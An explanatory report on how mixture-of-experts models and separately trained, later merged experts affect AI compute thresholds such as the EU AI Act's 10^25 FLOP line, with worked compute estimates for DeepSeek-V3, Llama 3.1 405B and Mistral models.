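# Mixture-of-experts models and compute thresholds: can capability be split across smaller models to avoid regulation?

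## What compute thresholds do and why mixture-of-experts models trouble them

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law places extra duties on an AI model's developer. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted one, and the United States had a federal one from October 2023 to January 2025. All four are based on the reasoning that the most capable models are the most likely to cause serious harm, that capability grows with training computation, and that computation is much easier to measure than harm.

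That reasoning assumes that each model is a single object with a single total of training computation. Mixture-of-experts models, neural networks in which only a few of many parallel blocks process any given piece of text, take far less computation to train than their size would suggest. Developers can also train blocks or whole models separately and then combine them into one system. If such methods produce a highly capable system while every count of computation stays low, the threshold will miss the kind of system lawmakers meant it to cover.

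### Counting training compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. These steps are carried out as additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

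The abbreviation is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Thresholds apply to the total number of operations, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues in a George Washington University law journal, compares to the distance a car has travelled. Slow chips that run for a year can reach the same total as fast chips that run for a month.

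For a dense model, meaning a neural network that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large dense language models, citing Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020). The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of text in the model's input, but that work is negligible in large models.

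Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, the model has 405 billion parameters and the team trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reports. The formula fits without adjustment because the model is dense. Meta chose that design over a mixture-of-experts one to keep training stable.

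Because the formula multiplies size by data, size alone is a poor guide to training compute. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. The Commission gives the example of an image model whose documentation lists 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method, so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The first method relies on records of the model's design and the second on records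 of machine use, and an outsider may be able to see only one of these.

### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Compute thresholds are attractive first because training compute is linked to capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute, parameters and data increase together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, could do almost no arithmetic, and that the ability then appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, the unevenness supports the article's case for thresholds, because if nobody can list in advance what the next large model will be able to do, it makes some sense to examine every model above a certain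 scale.

Developers can also estimate training compute before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested, because they have to book chips and budget for a training run months ahead. Under EU law, the European Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of knowing that they will cross the threshold. Those who expect to stay below it must keep tracking their totals during training.

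Outsiders can also check a model's training compute, at least in principle. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, so there is a record that the model's developer does not control. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* contrasts this with capability evaluations, where two competent evaluators may choose different tests and reach different verdicts. The same article acknowledges that the industry has no standard for measuring, auditing or reporting training compute.

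A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, because they cannot afford to reach it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. The number of developers a threshold covers depends heavily on where it is set and when they are counted. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the law-journal article. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024.

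Training compute does not measure danger, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. Those who defend using it want a first filter that identifies, with little effort, which models need closer scrutiny.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Rule | Figure | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk": notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Applies since August 2025 |
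| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | An indication that the model is "general-purpose": technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Non-binding guidance since July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A transparency report at release and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | Applies since January 2026 |
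| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

The lower of the two EU figures helps a developer work out whether the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply at all. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, creates a presumption that a model matches the most advanced ones. A developer whose model exceeds that figure may argue that it does not match them, and the Commission may designate a model below the figure if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

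The executive order set the 10^26 figure for the United States, and the figure remains in use there, although the order is no longer in force. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same number but covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 followed a year later with lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on the legal-news site Mondaq.

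The EU amended its AI Act for the first time in July 2026. The amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

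The 10^25 figure is less certain to last. The Commission included a review of it among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

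The American states' thresholds are ten times the EU's, which affects how much a developer would gain by avoiding either. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used almost four times the EU threshold but little more than a third of California's. A developer with a model of that size would not need to do anything to stay outside California's SB 53. To get under the EU threshold, it would have to make the same model with about a quarter of the computation, or have the computation counted in at least four pieces.

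### Three claims

People who worry that mixture-of-experts models will defeat compute thresholds tend to run together three different claims:

1. Sparsity, the use of only a small part of a network for each token, gives more capability per FLOP, so that a model can be highly capable and still fall below the threshold.
2. A developer can divide the training of a capable system among parts that each stay below the threshold.
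3. A developer can conceal the parts as unrelated models, so that no regulator knows to add them up.

Sparsity could weaken the link between computation and capability. When researchers apply the formula to a mixture-of-experts model, they count only the parameters used for each token; *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, states this convention. If Meta had built a model with the same 405 billion parameters and the same training text, but used only a tenth of the parameters for each token, the estimate would drop to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The lower estimate alone proves little, since the sparse model might also be much weaker. Whether sparsity weakens the link depends on how a sparse model compares with a dense one trained with the same amount of computation.

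Developers would adopt sparsity even if no threshold existed, because they want more capability for the same money, so the claim does not depend on any intent to avoid the law. If it holds, the affected developers have done nothing wrong, and the problem is that the legal threshold now corresponds to more capability than it did when lawmakers chose it, which inspectors cannot fix.

Dividing the work, by contrast, need not reduce the total compute. Four runs of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP add up to the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, yet each is below 10^25. It is uncertain whether four parts trained separately can come close to the result of one large run. But whether splitting avoids regulation ultimately depends on how the law counts compute. The developer gains nothing if a statute adds the four runs together, but if it treats them as four models, the developer has stayed within the rules and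 can say so openly. The Commission's guidelines already add up the training compute behind weights that a developer merges into one model. Several complete models that only pass work to one another are a harder case, because their weights remain separate.

Pistillo and Villalobos look for legal loopholes of this kind. They examine heavy fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), reusing an old model to train a new one, enlarging an existing model, and using extra compute when a model answers. Enlarging a model comes closest to splitting capability across models, because a developer turns a model below the threshold into a more capable one that is still below it. They do not cover mixture-of-experts designs, so their estimates of how much training compute each technique saves do not apply to those designs.

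Even when the rule clearly counts the parts together, a developer who knows they belong together could conceal this by presenting them as unrelated models, perhaps through different subsidiaries and cloud accounts. This is one form of compute structuring, which means dividing one large training workload into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold. The word "structuring" comes from banking, where it means splitting cash deposits for the same purpose. Under the AI Act, such a developer breaks a duty to notify, and the Commission may designate the model and impose a fine. But the regulator doesn't know that the parts belong together. A cloud company's invoice records chip-hours and need not show which model they were used for or what that model later became part of.

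Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another, partly because "expert" sounds like a small model that someone could train and register separately, then plug in later. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the experts are blocks inside one network, and the developer trains them all together in a single run with a single compute total. A large saving from sparsity therefore does not show that anyone can split the training, let alone hide it.

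## How a mixture-of-experts model works and how its training compute is counted

Experts are blocks inside the layers of a transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which modifies it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. A dense model has one feed-forward block per layer, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many feed-forward blocks, the experts, side by side in most of its layers, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

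The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published the design of its model DeepSeek-V3 in enough detail to trace how the model processes a token. It has 61 layers, of which the first three are dense. Each of the other 58 has 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

### One token through one layer

When a token reaches one of those 58 layers, it goes through attention first, and this part is the same for all tokens. The router then compares the token's list of numbers with a stored list for each of the 256 experts and turns each comparison into a score between 0 and 1. It keeps the eight highest-scoring experts and divides each of their scores by the sum of the eight, which gives eight weights that add up to one. The layer's result is a weighted sum:

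output = token + shared expert(token) + w1 × expert 1(token) + … + w8 × expert 8(token)

The model does not run the other 248 experts for this token. The output goes to the next layer, which has its own router and 256 experts.

In a toy layer with four experts, the router keeps the two with the highest scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps the first two experts and divides each of their scores by the sum of the two, 1.5, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

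Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, improve, and attract still more tokens, while the rest learn little. Uneven use also wastes hardware. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, and chips with unpopular experts would have stood idle. The usual remedy is to penalise the model during training for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the router adds to the expert's score only when choosing experts, not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, DeepSeek lowers the bonus of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of every underused one by the same amount. In the toy layer, the third expert would displace the second once its bonus was more than 0.3 higher than the second's.

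The router, the attention parts and the experts all learn in the same run. Training sends the error in the model's prediction back through the weighted sum to the chosen experts and the router, so each expert adapts to the rest of the model. An expert taken out of DeepSeek-V3 could not answer a question, because it only turns one list of 7,168 numbers into another. It cannot read text, relate one word to the next, or produce a word.

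The training hardware must be just as tightly connected. DeepSeek used one cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, eight to a machine, and at each sparse layer a token could be sent to experts on up to four machines and back. Even with that limit, communication took about as long as computation, until the engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time. If a developer put the experts of such a layer on clusters with no connection between them, no token could get through the layer.

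### What the experts specialise in

The names of some models add to the confusion over the word "expert". Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, sounds like eight models of seven billion parameters each, or 56 billion in total. It has 46.7 billion, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, because the eight experts in each layer share the same attention parameters. The router picks two of the eight experts in each layer, so each token uses 12.9 billion parameters.

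Mistral AI analysed its Mixtral model in 2024 and found that the experts specialised little by subject. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific preprints went to much the same experts. The router's choices followed surface features more closely, such as indentation in code.

Later in 2024, DeepSeek found that the pattern depends partly on how the developer balances the load. A penalty applied within each text pushes the model to spread even a text that is all code evenly over the experts. If the load only has to even out over a large batch of texts, some experts can process much of the code and little of an encyclopedia article. DeepSeek compared two models of 16 billion parameters, one trained with the penalty and one with the bonus method, on several kinds of text from the Pile, a public collection. Experts specialized more clearly by kind of text in the model trained with the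 bonus method. Looser balancing improved quality only slightly, lowering the prediction error in models of one billion parameters from 2.258 to 2.253.

Specialisation by subject is therefore a matter of degree, and it does not make an expert separable from the rest of the model. An expert that handles mostly code still works within a single layer, and the model combines its output with that of eight other experts.

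### Total and active parameters

An MoE model's size can be measured by its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or by its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) inventories DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer, in enough detail to calculate both.

Each expert in DeepSeek's model has 44 million parameters. A sparse layer stores 257 experts, which total 11.3 billion parameters. Attention and a tiny router add 0.19 billion, bringing the layer to 11.5 billion. Each token uses the attention parameters and nine experts, or 0.59 billion parameters per layer. The 58 sparse layers together store 667 billion parameters and use 34 billion per token. Adding the three dense layers and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back gives DeepSeek's published figures of 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion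 active.

Attention accounts for less than 2% of the parameters in a sparse layer but almost a third of those used to process each token. Adding more experts would increase the layer's total parameters almost in proportion to the number of experts, but would barely change the number used per token.

### Two counts on opposite sides of the EU threshold

With active parameters in place of all parameters, the formula for training compute becomes:

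C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 saw 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training run, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With total parameters the result would be:

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute was a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP when counted by active parameters and six times the threshold when counted by total parameters.

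Only the lower figure counts operations the chips performed. A chip performs operations on an expert's parameters only when the router sends that expert a token. Since the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert handles on average one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Multiplying by total parameters would be correct only if every expert had processed every token.

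The hardware records confirm this. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main run, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that number gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, an ordinary rate for an H800. The higher count would require 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about three times the chip's peak speed even in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for most of the work. So a count by total parameters would contradict any estimate from chip-hours, the other method the European Commission accepts.

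The lower figure leaves out the 124,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used for long-text training and final tuning, which add just under 5%. It also leaves out the compute for training a small extra module that predicts one further token. Neither brings the total close to 10^25.

### A model that could be close to the threshold

Mistral Large 4 is harder to place. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. At the time of the preview version in October 2026, Gerke, in *Large 4*, put the active number at about 49 billion. Mistral AI lists no number of training tokens, but the formula can be turned around to find how many it would take to reach the EU threshold:

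10^25 / (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

With 49 billion active parameters, the model would reach the threshold after training on 34 trillion tokens. That is about twice as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but less than the 36 trillion tokens in one of the Commission's examples, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

The hardware alone doesn't show whether training passed 10^25 operations, because the length of the run is unknown. Gerke reports that Mistral AI trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, an assumed round number, the cluster would pass 10^25 after about a month. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that three weeks of reinforcement learning (further training in which the model gets rewards for good answers) followed the preview, which also adds to the total.

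Counted by total parameters, the model would clearly exceed the threshold, passing 10^25 FLOP after only 1.6 trillion tokens. The same is true of its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Counted by total parameters, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 trillion tokens, far less text than developers now normally use for a model of this kind. Yet Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, on the company's legal site, classifies it as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. That classification fits a count by active parameters better, although Mistral AI gives no compute figure and does not explain the classification.

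| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% | 4.1 trillion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% | 129 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 9% | 79 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% | 45 trillion |
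| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% | 41 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 52 billion | 5% | 32 trillion |

### Hooker's objection: the rules did not say what to count

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote an essay against relying on compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised her case for policymakers. One of her complaints was that no rule of the time specified whether an MoE model's total should include the computation for every expert or only for those active when the model answers. She recommended counting every expert, because the model's performance depends on all of them.

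Adding up the computation that went into all the experts gives the lower of the two DeepSeek figures, although Hooker's recommendation can sound like an argument for the higher one. In each layer, 256 experts that each process one token in 32 do the same work as eight experts that process every token. The word "active" causes the confusion because it describes what happens to a single token, while every expert takes part over a whole training run. The recommendation therefore agrees with the formula that uses active parameters, and a rule that counts the operations performed leaves no loophole for ordinary MoE models.

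Hooker's point about ensembles is harder to answer. An ensemble is a set of complete models whose outputs are combined, for example by averaging. Each model had its own training run. Adding up the compute for those runs is easy, but whether a regulator should do so is a separate question. Hooker warned that counting only one final model could understate the risk, since ensembles often outperform any single member. She raised the same problem for chains in which one model's output becomes another's input, and for methods that train experts separately before joining them.

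Cohere asked policymakers to define the calculation more clearly, and warned that developers might otherwise game the thresholds instead of dealing with risks. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how such rules turn out, but this doesn't affect the point about ensembles.

### How much computation sparsity saves

Because the low count is correct, the first of the three claims depends on how much more capable a sparse model is than a dense one trained with the same compute.

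DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a similar amount of text to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, while Llama's was almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek ran the same tests on versions of both models that had not yet been tuned for conversation, and on the whole DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama. It scored 87.1 against 84.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 61.6 against 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 65.2 against 54.9 on the programming test HumanEval. Llama was ahead on some other tests, including one of factual recall, and was slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

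Sparsity does not explain all of this. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which probably helped on the tests where its lead is largest. It was also testing its own model. In the same results, Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba with less than a fifth of Llama's parameters, also beat Llama on MMLU (85.0) and MATH (54.4). Better data and training methods had evidently closed much of the gap without sparsity.

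To isolate the effect, researchers train sparse and dense models under the same conditions and compare their prediction error. The most direct measurement comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which is based on more than 300 trained models. It defines "efficiency leverage" as the computation a dense model needs divided by the computation a sparse model needs to perform equally well. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts this ratio from a model's design and tested it on a new MoE model with 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. The model matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, which gave a leverage of a little over seven, as the formula had predicted.

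Seven is a large number for a threshold, but the experiment was small. The sparse model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly a two-thousandth of the EU threshold. What happens on the way up depends on the form of the scaling laws. Suppose that, leaving aside the error no model can remove, prediction error falls with training compute C in the same way for both designs:

dense error = a × C^(−α), sparse error = b × C^(−α), with b smaller than a

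Setting the two errors equal gives the saving:

dense compute / sparse compute = (a/b)^(1/α)

C cancels, so the saving is the same factor at every scale. Because α is small, a slightly lower error at equal compute corresponds to a large saving in compute. With α at 0.05, about what Kaplan and colleagues measured for dense models, a sparse model whose error is 9% lower at equal compute could match the dense model's error with almost seven times less compute. If α is larger for sparse models than for dense ones, the saving grows as training runs get bigger.

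Researchers have not settled which of these describes the largest models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) distinguishes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant, not the exponent. But *Towards Greater Leverage* found that leverage rises with the compute budget as well as with sparsity. Regulators could correct once for a constant factor of seven, but if the factor grows, any fixed correction would go out of date.

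Making a model sparser also stops helping beyond a certain point. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Macau ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), varying the amount of data, the total and active sizes, the number of experts in use and the proportion of shared ones. Several of these factors helped only up to a point. The best share of active parameters got smaller as models grew, which fits the falling shares in the table above. A developer therefore cannot keep shrinking the active part to lower the compute count and expect the model to stay as good.

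### What sparsity costs in memory

A sparse model saves computation but still has to store every expert, because the next token may need any of them. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* puts the weights of DeepSeek-V3 at 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Its 37 billion active parameters alone would take 74 gigabytes. Mistral Large 4 needs about 610 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and Lautier reports that Mistral AI specifies four data-centre chips to run it. *Towards Greater Leverage* measured a sevenfold saving in computation, but the sparse model had almost three times as many parameters to store as the dense model it matched.

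*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted a single formula to dense and sparse models from over 280 experiments and concluded that an MoE model can make better use of memory than a dense one. For a given total size, a sparse model takes less compute per token to train, so the developer can train it on more text with the same compute. Whether sparsity wastes memory therefore depends on what the developer holds fixed. The largest models in the experiments had 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. A model of that size trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B would use only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the EU threshold.

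Memory limits how much a developer can increase sparsity to stay under a threshold. If DeepSeek had doubled the number of experts in each layer and changed nothing else, its training compute would have stayed at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the weights would have needed roughly 2,500 gigabytes of memory, and each expert would have been trained on half as many tokens.

### What this does to a threshold

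If the factor of seven holds at large scale, a sparse model trained with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as a dense model at the EU threshold, and a sparse model at the threshold would match a dense one trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The first claim would then be correct, and DeepSeek-V3 is an example, even if sparsity accounts for only part of its efficiency.

MoE models follow their own scaling laws, and a sparse model trained with more computation is still, on average, better than one trained with less. But sparse models need less training computation than dense models to reach the same capability. Since the Tencent researchers describe MoE as the consensus approach for large language models, this difference affects most leading developers alike, and a regulator could allow for much of it by lowering the threshold. However, no single threshold suits both designs, because one low enough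 to catch capable sparse models will also catch considerably weaker dense models.

In practice, developers have used much of the saving to build larger models. DeepSeek went from 21 billion active parameters in its second version to 37 billion in its third, and Mistral AI went from 41 billion in Large 3 to 52 billion in Large 4. A model with more active parameters needs less training text to cross the EU threshold. Mixtral would cross it at 129 trillion tokens and Mistral Large 4 at 32 trillion. Mistral Large 4 would need 320 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

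## Experts trained separately and joined into one model

Researchers can also train the experts of an MoE model first, in separate runs, and then join them into one model. Each expert can start as a block or a whole model. The result can have the same kind of layers and routers as DeepSeek-V3, whose experts were all trained together in a single run.

Experts can be trained together even when their chips are far apart. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed putting the experts of one network on thousands of volunteers' home computers. Those computers would send each other intermediate results throughout training, so the experts would still learn together. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, using weakly connected chips that synchronise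 less than usual but continue to do so throughout training. Both methods amount to a single training run with one compute total, over a slower network.

Separately trained experts could defeat a compute threshold only if four premises all hold:

1. Developers can train the parts of a capable model apart from one another.
2. Each part stays below the threshold.
3. The joined model is as capable as a single model trained above the threshold.
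4. The law does not add the parts together.

### Training the parts apart

In ordinary large-scale training, chips exchange updates after every step, so they need fast connections and must all be available at once. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues tried to remove these requirements. They trained one "seed" model on mixed text, copied it eight times, and trained each copy further on a single kind of text, such as court opinions. The copies exchanged no updates with one another.

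Li and colleagues joined the copies in two ways. They ran the copies side by side and averaged their predictions, giving more weight to the copies that had best predicted the preceding text. This is strictly an ensemble of complete models. They also averaged the copies' parameters, which gives a single model no larger than the seed. Neither method needs further training, only a small sample of text for setting the averaging weights. The researchers hoped that groups with small budgets could build large models together in this way.

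A developer can't fine-tune an ensemble as a single model. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, therefore joined the copies into one MoE model. They started from Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens, and trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code, and one on 42 billion tokens from Wikipedia. In each layer, they then used the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original as four experts, averaged the attention parameters, and added a new router that picks two experts for each token. They trained the joined model on another 80 billion tokens from all the data together. That stage is an ordinary joint run, but it accounts for only about 5% of the total compute once the seed model's training is included. The researchers trained the copies separately to reduce communication between chips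 and to make training more resilient, since a failed chip stops only one of the separate runs.

A final stage of training on all the data is impossible if the data cannot leave its owners. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) was designed for owners such as hospitals and financial firms, whose records are often confidential. The method starts from a public model with seven billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner builds a small MoE model with two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner trains one expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data and keeps the other expert and the attention parameters frozen. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen expert, the owners' experts work together when they are later combined.

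The router needs no joint training either. It scores experts much as DeepSeek-V3's router does, from the token's list of numbers, x, and a stored list for each expert, r_i:

score of expert i = r_i · x + b_i

The owner first sets r_i to an average that represents the owner's documents, then adjusts it while training the expert. To join the experts, a developer stacks the r_i lists into one table. Shi and colleagues added b_i, a small negative handicap, because each expert has competed only with the public one and must now compete with all the others. A developer can tune the router on five billion more tokens of public text, but the model works without this. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active.

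The main successor in 2026, *Train Separately, Merge Together* by Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, comes partly from the same group. The goal was to upgrade one skill of a finished model without retraining the rest. The team started from a fully trained seven-billion-parameter model and built experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts each went through further pretraining, training on instruction examples, and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts needed only the instruction examples.

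Freezing the shared parts, as Shi and colleagues had done, no longer worked. A tool-use expert had to learn new tokens, so it scored only 20.3 on its own subject when its input and output tables were frozen, against 46.4 when they could change. Morrison and colleagues therefore let more of the shared parameters change at each stage and averaged them when they joined the experts. They then trained only the router, on 5% of the instruction data.

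Developers of image and video generators have gone further. In *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026), experts train on different clusters of data without exchanging anything, and a router combines them when the system generates an image. *Paris 2.0* (2026) describes video experts of 11 billion parameters trained from scratch with no common seed.

The language-model experts can therefore be trained on different machines at different times, as the first premise requires. But somebody has to coordinate them, because in these methods they share an architecture and nearly always a starting model.

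### Keeping each part below the threshold

The second premise depends on whether the seed counts towards each part. Every expert contains what the seed learned, so the natural total for an expert is the seed's compute plus its own. Suppose that a project uses total compute T, spends a share s of it on the seed, and divides the rest equally among n experts. Then:

compute behind one expert = T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

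To keep this below the EU threshold, the developer needs:

T < 10^25 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Li and colleagues got their best results when the seed took 40–60% of the compute. If the seed takes half and eight experts split the rest equally, the whole project can use up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP before any expert reaches the threshold. More experts would raise this limit only slightly, and never past 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the seed alone would then reach the threshold.

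Eight experts could match the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B only if the seed took no more than 16% of the total. That may be possible, since Li and colleagues found that results varied little for seed shares between 20% and 80%, and that even a 10% share improved results strongly compared with no seed. But the later methods rely much more on the seed, which accounts for about 78% of the total compute in Branch-Train-MiX. At that share, a project's total compute could not exceed the threshold by as much as 30%, however many experts it had.

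This limit disappears if the developer takes another company's finished model as the seed and counts only its own runs. A seed trained with just under 10^25 FLOP and eight experts, each trained with almost as much, would total nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The second premise is therefore easy to satisfy when the seed's compute is excluded, but otherwise hard to satisfy by a useful margin.

### Comparisons with a single model

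Testing the third premise requires comparing a joined model with a single model that uses the same total compute. Several experiments come close, the most explicit being *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026), a single-author preprint. Kumaresan trained three specialists, one each on code, science and fiction, for 2,000 steps each, and compared the joined system with one model trained for 6,000 steps on all three subjects. The specialists and the single model all started from the same partly trained model.

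| Experiment | Total training compute | Share of training done apart | Single-run baseline | Result, joined against single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, eight experts of 1.3 billion parameters | At most 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 50% | Dense, 1.3 billion | Perplexity 14.6 against 16.3 |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, four experts from a 7-billion seed | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 18% | Dense, 7 billion | Average score 47.9 against 44.5 |
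| Shi and colleagues, four experts from a 7-billion seed | About 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 13% | Ordinary MoE | Average score 47.8 against 46.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, three experts from an OLMo 2 seed | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2% | Dense, 7 billion | Average score 52.8 against 49.8 |
| Kumaresan, three experts of 1 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.1% | Dense, 1 billion | Prediction error 2.090 against 2.097 |

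Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better in the first and last rows. The compute totals come from the formula for training compute, except in the first row, where the total is an upper limit calculated from 7,000 chip-hours at the chips' peak speed.

The joined model did better in all five comparisons. Li and colleagues found the same result at four model sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their ensemble was larger than the dense model and took more compute to run, but the advantage remained when they averaged the experts into a single model the size of the dense one. On the kinds of text used in training, the averaged model had a perplexity of 13.4, against 14.2 for the dense model.

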